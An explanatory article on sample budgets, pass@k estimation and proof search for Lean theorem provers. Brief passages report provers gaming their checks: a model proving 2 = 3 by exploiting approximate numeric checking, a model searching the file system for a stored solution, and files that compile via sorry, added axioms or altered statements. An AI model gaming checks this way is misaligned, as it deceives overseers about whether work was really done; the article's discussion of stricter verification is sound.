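# Test-time compute in formal theorem proving: sample budgets and proof search

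## What a sample budget counts and how pass@k is computed

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is a proof assistant, which combines such a language with a program that checks the proofs. Language models can write Lean proofs, but they seldom prove a hard theorem on the first try, so users give them more test-time compute, which is computation at the moment of use. A model may write many independent proofs, explore a tree of partial proofs, or use Lean's error messages to revise a failed proof. A published success rate means little unless readers know how much computation was used, and papers report that amount in several incompatible ways.

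### A small Lean proof

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, introduce Lean with a fact about whole numbers: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. In the current version, Lean 4, a proof can look like this:

```lean
theorem add_both (m n k : Nat) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih => omega
```

The first line names three natural numbers and a hypothesis `h`, and puts the claim after the last colon. What follows `by` is a series of tactics, commands that transform the current goal or close it. The proof state is the list of goals that still need a proof, with the hypotheses available for each. At the start it holds one goal, n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` replaces that goal with two. One is n + 0 ≤ m + 0, which `exact h` closes, because it is the hypothesis itself once Lean simplifies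 the zeros away. The other is n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), and it comes with a new hypothesis `ih`, that the claim holds for k. `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, closes it. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof. (It would also have accepted `omega` alone in place of all three lines. Most theorems have many proofs, and any of them will do.)

Repeated attempts are useful in formal proving because every step of a proof is checked by what *OProver* (2026) describes as a small, trusted kernel. Suppose a model writes 5,000 proofs of a theorem in English and exactly one is right. Somebody has to find it among 4,999 others that may look just as good, and *Seed-Prover* (2025) notes that checking an informal proof is hard even by hand, since each step needs care. If the 5,000 proofs are in Lean, a program can check them, and one accepted proof is enough. In many other uses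 of language models, the user must still pick out the right answer, so the chance that at least one answer is right is only an upper bound on the chance that the user ends up with a right one. In Lean the two chances are the same, because the checker identifies the correct proof.

### What counts as solved

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *h1* that a file can compile without proving the theorem. It may contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step, add an axiom that assumes the hard part, or change the statement. Their system, h1, keeps a model working on one proof until it succeeds or the money runs out. To catch such files, h1 sends each submission to an outside checker, SafeVerify, which compares the compiled file with a protected copy of the original statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the new declarations through the kernel.

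Scores depend on which proofs the rules accept. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling and running code, so the proof relies on the compiled program as well as the kernel. Moalla and colleagues rescreened the proofs of AxProverBase, a simpler system they had rerun as a baseline, and removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs, about four per run, for using this tactic. The theorems may well be true and the computations correct, but the proofs did not meet the stricter standard. One of the paper's headline charts still shows the baseline's unscreened counts, so two solve counts in the same paper can follow different rules.

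A proof can pass every check and still not solve the intended problem if the formal statement is wrong. Lample and colleagues give a valid proof of a problem from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad whose formal version included the expression b + d − a + c in a hypothesis. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero (3 − 5 is 0), so the hypothesis did not have its intended meaning. The error made the problem easier, and the proof fails on the corrected statement. Similarly, h1 disproved a formal version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that was missing a hypothesis.

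Search is good at finding such holes. Lample and colleagues also built a small proving environment outside Lean, whose first versions checked numerical facts approximately. Their model learned to prove anything in it, including 2 = 3, by applying exponentials to both sides until both rounded to zero. Lean's kernel doesn't round this way, but models working in Lean are also under pressure to get around the mathematics. Moalla and colleagues saw their model use a Lean tool to search the file system for a stored solution, and had to add an instruction saying that none existed.

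### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Most of the numbers below come from two sets of formal statements, miniF2F and PutnamBench. miniF2F has 244 test problems at the level of school competitions, mainly algebra, number theory and inequalities. PutnamBench formalises problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and its 2026 Lean version has 672 problems. Earlier versions were smaller, and *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 6 out of 640.

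The best systems now solve nearly every problem in miniF2F and PutnamBench. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F problems with one run of its pipeline on each, and the other two after several more runs that started from informal proofs. Moalla and colleagues leave out miniF2F because modern models "essentially saturate" it. On PutnamBench, Aleph Prover and Humanfia had both solved all 672 problems by 27 August 2026. h1's October paper reports that it solved 670 in a single run per problem and the last two after eight further attempts at each. The perfect scores were possible partly because the benchmark's maintainers had meanwhile corrected some formal statements, including one of h1's last two.

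Provers that use less compute score far below this. *OProver*, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reaches 93.3% on miniF2F but 11.3% on PutnamBench at pass@32. So PutnamBench still separates systems by how much compute they use. The older miniF2F results, from years when good provers solved about half the problems, are useful for seeing how success rates change with budget, but they are out of date as a guide to what AI can now prove.

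### From one problem's odds to pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Take a single problem, and let each independent attempt succeed with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 3% with 32 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 8,192. More attempts also make it more likely that one will exploit a loophole in the checking. If one attempt in 10,000 does this, the chance of it happening at least once is 0.3% with 32 attempts and 56% with 8,192. A large budget may therefore need stricter checks than a small one.

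In practice nobody knows p. What an experimenter has is a record: n attempts at a problem, of which Lean accepted m. The tempting move is to put m/n into the formula in place of p. There is a better one, which asks what would have happened had the experimenter drawn only k of those n attempts. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − m, k) of them contain no success, so the share with at least one success is

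1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is because any k of the n attempts are independent, so each subset of k attempts contains a success with that probability, and averaging over the subsets doesn't change the expected value.

Suppose 2 of 64 recorded attempts succeed (n = 64, m = 2) and k = 32. A choice of 32 attempts misses both successes with probability (32/64) × (31/63) = 0.246, so the estimate is 0.754. Plugging in p = 2/64 instead gives 1 − (62/64)^32, or about 0.638, nearly twelve percentage points lower. The plug-in value is lower because it treats the 32 attempts as drawn with replacement from the 64, so some draws are repeats. It is also too low on average, because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the without-replacement estimates over all its problems.

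When k equals n, the estimator gives 0 if m is zero and 1 otherwise, whether Lean accepted one attempt or half of them. The estimate is still unbiased, but it does no averaging within a problem, so the score depends on whether the borderline problems happened to be solved. If 20 of miniF2F's 244 problems each had an independent 50% chance of being solved at the budget in question, the score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, which could not be seen from a single run.

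*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports 54.9% ± 0.7 on miniF2F with 3,200 whole proofs per problem and 58.4% ± 0.6 with 25,600, but 60.2% with no spread for 102,400. Wu and colleagues likewise give spreads for up to 64 passes but none for 256. One miniF2F problem is 0.41 percentage points, so a one-point lead between two single runs like these is a difference of two or three problems.

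### Reading a budget

A budget written as a single number, such as 8192, is the number of complete proofs sampled, each written in one model output and then checked. Other budgets are products whose factors depend on the method. RMaxTS, HTPS (HyperTree Proof Search) and best-first search are all forms of tree search. Best-first search always extends the partial proof with the highest score.

| Budget | Method | Factors | Product | One unit |
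|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8192 | Whole-proof generation | complete proofs | 8,192 | a full proof and one Lean check |
| 16 × 6400 | RMaxTS, Xin and colleagues | searches × model outputs | 102,400 | an attempt to finish a partial proof, and one check |
| 64 × 5000 | HTPS, Lample and colleagues | searches × expansions | 320,000 | 8 to 48 tactics, each run in Lean |
| 2 × 32 × 600 | Best-first and critic-guided search, Wu and colleagues | passes × tactics per expansion × expansions | 38,400 | one tactic, run in Lean |
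| 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 | Refinement, *Seed-Prover* | attempts × refinements | 64 to 256 | a full proof or a revision of one, and one check |

A budget of 16 × 6400 can also mean plain sampling, because Xin and colleagues write large numbers of whole proofs as products to match their search budgets. They describe the second factor of HTPS's budget as a count of model generations, but in the original HTPS paper it is a limit on expansions, and each search draws the number of tactics per expansion at random from 8, 16, 32 and 48. If all 64 searches ran to the limit, they would generate about 8 million tactics per problem. In the budget 2 × 32 × 600, one of the two passes is ordinary best-first search, and in the other a second model, the critic, picks the state to extend.

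*Goedel-Prover* (2025) gives figures that allow an estimate of how long it takes to sample short whole proofs. Sampling 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements took six hours on 64 H100 graphics processors, or about 74,000 proofs per processor-hour. At that rate, one processor would take under seven minutes to sample 8,192 proofs for one problem and about 27 hours to do so for every problem in the miniF2F test set. With a budget of 102,400 proofs per problem, the whole test set would take about 340 hours.

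A tactic is far shorter than a proof, often a single line, but each one needs its own call to Lean. In *BFS-Prover* (2025), the model samples several tactics for a state, and Lean runs each one, producing a new valid state, a finished proof or an error. Checking tactics can take more machine time than generating them. Wu and colleagues used about eleven CPU hours for every GPU hour. In refinement, the model has to read the failed proof and Lean's messages before it writes each new proof. *Seed-Prover* treats its 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 setting as equal to pass@64 to pass@256, which is correct as a count of outputs but doesn't account for their length.

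The products do not share a unit, so it is easy to compare them wrongly. Xin and colleagues remark that their model needs "only 3200" whole proofs to reach 54.9% on miniF2F, where an earlier tree-search system used 64 × 3200 samples to reach 54.5%. In the tree-search budget, 3200 is 32 tactics times 100 expansions. The ratio of 64 therefore compares single tactics with complete proofs, which contain many tactics and, in this model's case, written reasoning between them. The whole-proof model may be more efficient, but not by a factor of 64, and the size of any gain cannot be worked out from the counts alone.

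The pass@k formula does not make the comparison valid either, because it assumes independent attempts. Separate searches are independent, but each expansion within a search depends on earlier ones. From 64 recorded HTPS searches, one can estimate the success rate for 8 searches, but not for 64 searches each an eighth as long.

Even a budget of one is ambiguous, because a single attempt can include many rounds. Chung and colleagues report pass@1 for a pipeline that may revise its plan up to 8 times on a miniF2F problem and 16 times on a PutnamBench problem. AxProverBase's results are also reported as pass@1, and it allows 50 rounds. One of h1's successful single attempts went through 1,123 rounds.

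## Drawing many independent proofs: how success grows with k

The simplest way to use a sample budget is to have the model write k complete, independent proofs of a theorem and check each one with Lean. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this repeated sampling. A model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and the temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Repeated sampling needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the model always takes the most likely token and all k proofs would be the same.

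Someone who only wants the theorem proved can stop at the first proof Lean accepts. A theorem that the model proves once in ten tries then costs about ten attempts, however high the cap, while a theorem it never proves uses up the whole budget. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL this way on miniF2F, with up to 64 attempts per theorem. The model wrote 13,159 proofs. The 202 theorems it failed to prove took 12,928 of them, and the 42 it did prove took only 231, fewer than six each. Nearly all the computation in a large budget goes to problems that stay unsolved. (Researchers who want the whole pass@k curve have to keep sampling after a success, because the estimator needs the number of successes.)

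### The miniF2F record

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collects the miniF2F scores of the main whole-proof provers up to mid-2025. The table below shows these scores and adds those of *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The last column divides the total gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Prover | Parameters | Smallest budget | Larger budgets | Points per doubling |
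|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 7B | 57.6% at 32 | 62.7% at 3200 | 0.8 |
| STP | 7B | 61.2% at 128 | 65.0% at 3200, 67.6% at 25,600 | 0.8 |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72B | 68.85% at 32 | 80.74% at 8192 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B | 75.6% at 32 | 82.0% at 8192 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | 82.4% at 32 | 88.9% at 8192 | 0.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32B | 88.1% at 32 | 92.2% at 8192 | 0.5 |
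| Pythagoras-Prover | 32B | 89.8% at 32 | 92.6% at 1024, 93.03% at 2048 | 0.5 |

A better model often helped more than a very large sample budget. Kimina-Prover Preview solved more problems with 32 samples than STP did with 25,600, and the large DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved more with 32 than Kimina-Prover Preview did with 8,192. These comparisons are rough because the newer models also write far longer outputs, and some of the newer scores were measured on a version of miniF2F with corrected statements.

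A later 70-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover reached 84.0% with 32 samples and 87.7% with 1024. Its well-known score of 92.2% does not belong on these curves, because it used test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the model further during the test, and Lin and colleagues list its budget as unknown.

### Testing the log-linear claim

Lin and colleagues give the score at every doubling of the budget for two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2. These scores allow a direct test of the claim that the gain is log-linear, meaning that each doubling adds the same number of points. An average gain per doubling is not enough for this test, because the curve could still be flattening out.

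| k | 8B model | Gain in points | 32B model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.6% | | 88.1% | |
| 64 | 86.1% | 1.5 | 89.8% | 1.7 |
| 128 | 86.5% | 0.4 | 90.5% | 0.7 |
| 256 | 87.0% | 0.5 | 91.0% | 0.5 |
| 512 | 87.4% | 0.4 | 91.6% | 0.6 |
| 1024 | 87.9% | 0.5 | 91.8% | 0.2 |
| 2048 | 88.5% | 0.6 | 92.0% | 0.2 |
| 4096 | 89.3% | 0.8 | 92.2% | 0.2 |
| 8192 | 90.2% | 0.9 | 92.2% | 0.0 |

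After the first doubling of samples, the 8B model gains about half a point per doubling, and somewhat more towards the end, which is roughly log-linear. The 32B model's gain per doubling falls from 1.7 points to zero. Over the whole range, 256 times as many samples raised its total from about 215 solved problems to 225, out of 244. The claim of log-linear growth therefore holds only for the 8B model, although both models were tested on the same benchmark and had nearly the same training.

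### Why the curve rises steadily and then bends

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem rises from near zero to near one as k goes from well below 1/p to well above it. The benchmark's curve is the average of these curves over all its problems, so its slope at a given k depends on how many problems have a p close to 1/k.

Suppose the values of p are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a and b. As many problems then have odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The density of problems at p is 1/(p ln(b/a)), and the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over that spread is

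(1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p dp, with p running from a to b.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp turns the integral into that of (1 − e^(−u))/u from ka to kb. The integrand behaves like 1/u once u is large, which makes the integral grow as a logarithm. When ka is far below 1 and kb far above it, the integral is about ln(kb) + 0.577, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. So

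pass@k ≈ (ln(kb) + 0.577) / ln(b/a), for k well between 1/b and 1/a.

Each doubling of k adds ln 2 / ln(b/a) to the score, regardless of k. If a is one in a million and b is 1, each doubling adds about five percentage points, and the score rises from 29% at 32 samples to 69% at 8192.

The line has to bend, because a success rate can't pass 100%. In this example, the formula reaches 100% at about 560,000 samples, where the true average is about 96%. By then k is close to 1/a, the model is working through the hardest problems, and no harder ones remain to supply the next gain. If the model has no chance on some problems, the curve flattens below 100%.

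The gains in the Goedel-Prover-V2 table therefore roughly show how many problems fall at each level of difficulty. The 32B model had about four problems with odds near 1 in 50 per sample, but only about one that needed between 1,024 and 8,192 samples. The 19 problems it left unsolved probably have odds well below 1 in 8,192. They are unlikely to be false statements, since Goedel-Architect later solved all of miniF2F.

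Brown and colleagues fitted a different curve after drawing 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. They found that −ln(pass@k) was often close to the power law A × k^(−c). Once most problems are solved, −ln(pass@k) is nearly the share still unsolved, so under this law each doubling of k removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. But the chance of failing on any one problem falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain how both can be true. They prove that the power law appears at large k if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(c−1), and that under mild conditions it appears only then. The logarithmic spread above is the limiting case c = 0, which needs a cut-off at a.

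Neither curve is a law of theorem proving. The first doubling of k removed 14% of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's failures and the last removed none, which is inconsistent with a power law. Brown and colleagues also got their poorest fit on Lean, using 130 miniF2F problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help produce these regular curves by choosing problems with a spread of difficulty, and a set of a few hundred problems may not have the right spread.

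Their account does suggest another way to forecast pass@k. One can fit a distribution to the problems' single-attempt success rates and calculate pass@k from that, instead of extending the curve. On synthetic data, this matched the accuracy of ordinary curve fitting while using two to four orders of magnitude less sampling. For a prover, the method is weakest on problems with no successes. A hundred failures on a problem show that its success rate is probably below a few per cent, but not whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the forecast at large k depends on that difference.

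### When training narrows the range of proofs

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large k. For example, a model that solves one problem with probability 0.3 per attempt and another with probability 0.01 has an average pass@1 of 15.5% and pass@256 of 96%. If training changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.001, pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 61%.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, observed this in Lean. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model trained on example proofs, and applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 32 proofs of each theorem, Lean checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the original with 1 to 16 attempts, but worse with several hundred. They found that this was because training mostly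 reinforced correct proofs that were already likely and almost never the rarest ones. At large k, rare proofs matter most. For a theorem with a 1 in 512 chance of success per attempt, raising p by a fifth lifts pass@512 from 63% to 70%, while the same change for a theorem with a 1 in 2 chance adds almost nothing at that budget.

The remedy was to reduce the reward for likely proofs by up to a quarter. The revised model, trained on a larger set of theorems, scored 88.8% on the held-out theorems at 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned version scored 87.5%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lower the success rate at that budget, and how much it reduces diversity depends on the training recipe.

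Lin and colleagues met the same problem late in training Goedel-Prover-V2, when pass@1 kept rising and pass@32 fell. They averaged the model's parameters with those of the model it had started from:

(1 − α) × starting parameters + α × trained parameters.

They averaged the trained model with the starting model after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning. Giving the starting model more weight lowered pass@1, but pass@32 was highest at an intermediate mixture. They tried values of α from 0.6 to 0.9. α is most likely the trained model's weight, although the paper once describes it as the starting model's. The averaging happens once, before the prover is used, so it adds no compute to each proof.

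Burton tried to restore variety at inference time. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 42 miniF2F problems with 32 samples and no more with 64. With a fixed schedule of prompts, most of which forced the proof to begin with a particular tactic, such as `intros` or `norm_num`, it solved 60 with 64 samples. At 16 samples, rewording the instruction did not change the total, and adding irrelevant comments lowered it. Without the schedule, 65% of all attempts began with one of three tactics.

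The improvement at 16 samples held up across three random seeds, averaging 12 more problems. Burton's explanation, that reinforcement learning causes the plateau, has much weaker support. The plateau comes from a single run, and Goedel-Prover-SFT, which had no reinforcement learning, also solved no more problems at 32 samples than at 16. Forced openings made its results worse. Burton argues that reinforcement learning both created the model's ability and narrowed it, because the untrained base model proved nothing. But He and colleagues measured 47.1% with 32 samples for the intermediate version, which was trained on example proofs alone, and 49.2% for the reinforcement-learned model, where Burton got 17.2%. Something in Burton's set-up, perhaps its limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt, was lowering the model's score, and other provers easily solved almost all the extra problems. Varied openings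 may therefore have compensated for a poor set-up more than they extended what the model could prove.

### Counting tokens instead of samples

A sample can be a few lines of Lean or many pages of reasoning followed by Lean. *EconProver* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the tokens a model generates across all its attempts. The paper tests DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in both of its modes on miniF2F. Each figure below is the average number of tokens per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts.

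| Attempts | Tokens per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with long reasoning | 4,488 | 58.6% |
| 8 short | 3,544 | 63.1% |
| 16 short | 7,088 | 65.6% |
| 32 short | 14,176 | 68.0% |
| 32 with long reasoning | 143,616 | 75.8% |

Eight short attempts succeed more often than one long attempt and use fewer tokens, but this advantage disappears as the number of attempts grows. Going from 32 short attempts to 8,192 raised the success rate by about seven points, which only matched 32 long attempts and used roughly 25 times as many tokens. Short attempts use tokens efficiently on the easier problems, while long reasoning helps most on the olympiad-level ones. Li and colleagues also found that later attempts mostly repeated openings the model had already tried.

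Their method, EconProver, reduces both kinds of waste. They first train the model to reason at length only when it is unlikely to find a direct proof. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, this cut the average attempt from 4,488 tokens to 1,186, while the score at 32 attempts fell from 75.8% to 75.4%. They then train eight prefixes (short learned inputs placed before the problem), each on problems of a different difficulty. They divide the attempts among these prefixes to make the proofs more varied. Applied to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the full method solved 84.0% with 16 attempts of about 2,900 tokens, compared with 84.4% for the original model with 32 attempts of about 12,300. It solved one problem fewer using 12% of the tokens. This comparison excludes the extra training, so the saving is largest for someone with many theorems to prove.

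### Objections to very large k

The most obvious objection to drawing so many samples is the compute required. At 12,300 tokens per attempt, 8,192 attempts use about 100 million tokens for every problem that stays unsolved. The last problems to be solved also take by far the most attempts. If Goedel-Prover-V2-32B stopped working on each problem after its first successful proof, raising the limit from 32 to 64 samples per problem would take about 900 more attempts over the whole benchmark and solve four more problems. Raising it from 1,024 to 8,192 would take about 140,000 more attempts and solve one more problem.

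As in the older papers, scores at the largest budgets have no error margins. Lin and colleagues give margins for most scores at 32 samples but for none at 8,192. Pythagoras-Prover's record of 93.03% is two problems ahead of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's 92.2%, and neither score has a margin. The problem-by-problem comparison from Leang and colleagues, who reran both provers, is more convincing. Eight problems were solved only by their own Pythagoras-Prover, and one only by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B.

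A model's score at a large sample budget can be much higher than its success rate on a single attempt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scores 82% at 8,192 samples, but 58.6% on a single attempt with long reasoning. The budget can also change how models compare. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B leads Kimina-Prover Preview by nearly seven points at 32 samples, but by little more than one at 8,192. Pythagoras-Prover-32B trails Goedel-Prover-V2-32B at 32 samples (89.8% against 90.4%) when Goedel-Prover can revise its failed proofs, but draws level at 1,024. An author who reports only one budget for each model can therefore choose the more flattering comparison.

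Defenders of large budgets reply, correctly in the case of Lean, that a checked proof is a real result however many attempts failed before it. Repeated sampling is less useful when there is no automatic way to check which answers are correct. On math word problems, Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the usual methods for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

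Although the proof checker settles whether a theorem has been proved, a model's score at 8,192 samples isn't necessarily a good guide to how it will do with fewer. A mathematician who needs one particular lemma may reasonably accept thousands of failed attempts, while someone with ten thousand routine lemmas and only a few attempts for each should choose a prover by its success rate at small k.

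## Searching over partial proofs: best-first search, HTPS and RMaxTS

If Lean rejects the tenth tactic in a proof, independent sampling discards the nine before it and starts again from the theorem statement. Tree search keeps the proof states that those nine tactics reached and uses a rule to choose which state to work on next. It requires extra calls to Lean and may pick a poor state with its rule.

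### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a queue of proof states, each with a score. At the start the queue holds only the theorem. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Take the state with the highest score out of the queue.
2. Sample a few tactics for it from the language model.
3. Run each tactic in Lean and drop the ones that cause an error.
4. Score the new states and add them to the queue, or stop if one of them has no goals left.

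The score usually comes from the model's own probabilities. The simplest version adds up log p for every tactic on the path to a state, which gives the log of the probability that the model would choose exactly that path. Since each p is below 1, each log is negative, and the score falls with every tactic. *BFS-Prover* corrects for this by dividing by a power of the path's length L:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α, with α between 0 and 1.

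Suppose the queue holds two states. Path A reaches the first in two tactics, each with a low probability under the model, and path B reaches the second in eight, each with a fairly high probability.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tactics | 2 | 8 |
| Probability of each | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score with α = 0 (plain sum) | −3.22 | −4.09 |
| Score with α = 0.5 | −2.28 | −1.44 |
| Score with α = 1 (average) | −1.61 | −0.51 |

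The plain sum ranks A first, although the model gave each step of B three times the probability. With α at 0.5 or 1, B ranks first. But too much normalisation can favour long, useless chains. With α = 1, a chain of safe, useless tactics that each have probability 0.95 scores −0.05 at any length, so it stays near the front of the queue.

In its main test, BFS-Prover used α = 0.5, two tactics per expansion and up to 600 expansions per pass. It solved 64.98% of miniF2F with 64 passes and 70.83% with 2,048, or about 1.2 points per doubling. The normalisation's contribution to these scores is unclear, because *BFS-Prover* gives a separate score only for α = 0.5. During training α was 0, and the average length of the proofs found still rose from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one. A search that ranks by plain summed log-probability can therefore find long proofs if the model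 assigns each step a high enough probability.

### HyperTree Proof Search

One tactic can create several goals, and the proof must solve all of them. For example, applying transitivity to 3 < 5 with 6 as the middle term leaves the goals 3 < 6 and 6 < 5. The first is easy, but proving it doesn't help because the second is false.

HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), which Lample and colleagues introduced, treats each goal as a node and each tactic as a link from a goal to the full set of subgoals the tactic creates. HTPS guides its search with the language model's probability P for each tactic and a critic's estimate of the chance that the search can prove a given goal. The search repeats three steps.

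In selection, it starts at the theorem, picks a tactic, and goes down into every subgoal of that tactic, picking a tactic for each in turn. It stops at goals that it has already solved or has not yet expanded. The result is a partial proof tree, and proving all its open goals would prove the theorem. For Lean, the rule is to pick the tactic t at goal g with the largest value of

Q(g, t) + c × P(t | g) × √(total visits to g) / (1 + visits to t),

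leaving aside an adjustment for selections that run in parallel. Q is the average value that t has earned so far, and c is a constant. At first the second term dominates and the search follows the model's preferences. As visits add up, that term shrinks and Q takes over.

During expansion, the model samples tactics for each open goal, and Lean runs them. A goal counts as solved once some tactic leaves no subgoals or only solved ones. It counts as invalid if every sampled tactic fails or leads to an invalid subgoal. An invalid goal may still be provable, since the model may not have sampled the right tactic.

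In back-propagation, a solved goal gets the value 1, an invalid goal 0, and any other open goal the critic's estimate. A parent's value is the product of its subgoals' values. Suppose a tactic splits the theorem into goals A and B. A has two subgoals, one solved and one that the critic puts at 0.5, and B has one subgoal at 0.8. Then A has value 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, B has value 0.8, and the theorem has value 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The search adds this 0.4 to the tactic's running total, and Q is that total divided by the number of visits. If this is the first visit and the second gives 0.2, Q becomes 0.3.

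Lample and colleagues multiply the subgoals' values, assuming for simplicity that the subgoals are independent. The resulting value is lower when more goals are still open, but a proof's length alone doesn't reduce it.

HTPS solved 41.0% of miniF2F with 64 searches per problem, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f, an earlier prover that used best-first search. The two systems also differed in model and training, so the 4.4-point gap does not isolate the effect of the search algorithm.

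### RMaxTS

In best-first search and HTPS, the model generates one tactic at a time. In RMaxTS, which Xin and colleagues built for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, it generates the rest of the proof at once. If Lean finds an error, the search discards everything from the first error onward, splits the valid part into tactics, and adds them to the tree as a chain of nodes, one for each proof state. If different code leads to the same state, it shares a node.

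The search chooses where to resume by moving down from the root. At each node it either moves to a child or stops and expands that node, so it can return to the middle of an old path. It then gives the model the code up to that point, with the current proof state added as a comment, and the model writes a new ending.

RMaxTS gives a reward of 1 whenever an expansion adds at least one new node, and 0 otherwise. This steers the search towards places where the model still reaches new states. A reward for finished proofs could not guide the search, because it would be zero until the search was over.

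Such places run out of new states, but an ordinary average would stay high long afterwards. RMaxTS therefore gives old rewards less weight. For an option tried n times with rewards R₁ to R_n, let

W = γ^(n−1) R₁ + … + γ R_(n−1) + R_n and N = 1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1), with γ = 0.99.

The search picks the option with the largest W/N + √(2 ln(ΣN) / N), where ΣN is the sum of N over all the options at that node. The second term favours options with few recent trials. If an option led to new nodes in each of its first 100 trials and in none of the next 100, its plain average is 0.50, but its W/N is 0.27.

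### The same model with and without search

Xin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL both ways on miniF2F, counting each model output as one sample.

| Samples per problem | Whole proofs | RMaxTS | Difference in points | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3200 | 54.9% ± 0.7 | 55.0% ± 0.7 | 0.1 | less than 1 |
| 4 × 6400 | 58.4% ± 0.6 | 59.6% ± 0.6 | 1.2 | about 3 |
| 16 × 6400 | 60.2% | 62.7% | 2.5 | 6 |

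At 3,200 samples, the difference between the two methods is far smaller than the reported error. At 4 × 6400, it is twice the reported error, which is the standard deviation between runs. Each score there is an average of four runs, so the difference is nearly three standard errors and probably real. At 16 × 6400, each method has only one run and no reported error. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points there too, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, and the observed difference of 2.5 points is about three times that.

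Other runs support a small advantage for search. Xin and colleagues tested the model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without written reasoning, at both of the larger budgets. RMaxTS did better than plain sampling in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Between those budgets, plain sampling gained 0.9 points each time the number of samples doubled. At that rate, it would need about two and a half times as many samples to make up the 1.2-point difference.

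The saving in generated tokens is larger, because RMaxTS generates only the missing part of a proof. At 3,200 samples, its outputs averaged 245 tokens, compared with 496 for whole proofs. But the model has to process the existing part each time.

Building a tree is not enough to beat plain sampling. When Xin and colleagues removed the reward for new nodes, the discounting or the proof state in the prompt, the score with a sample budget of 4 × 6400 fell to 58.2–58.6%, about the same as plain sampling.

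### Steeper slopes on FormalMATH-Lite

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how provers improve with budget on FormalMATH-Lite, a set of 425 high-school and undergraduate problems. STP, which sampled whole proofs, rose from 48.59% to 53.17% when its budget grew from 32 proofs to 3,200. BFS-Prover rose from 27.10% to 45.88% when its budget grew from 1 pass to 32, with up to 3,200 tactics per pass. STP therefore gained about 0.7 percentage points per doubling of the budget, and BFS-Prover about 3.8.

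BFS-Prover's steeper slope does not show that search is better, because a prover that starts low has many easier problems left to solve as its budget grows. STP had already solved most of these with 32 samples, and its lowest score is above BFS-Prover's highest. BFS-Prover's curve had not flattened by 32 passes, and two more doublings at the same rate would bring it level with STP's best score, but the experiment did not go that far.

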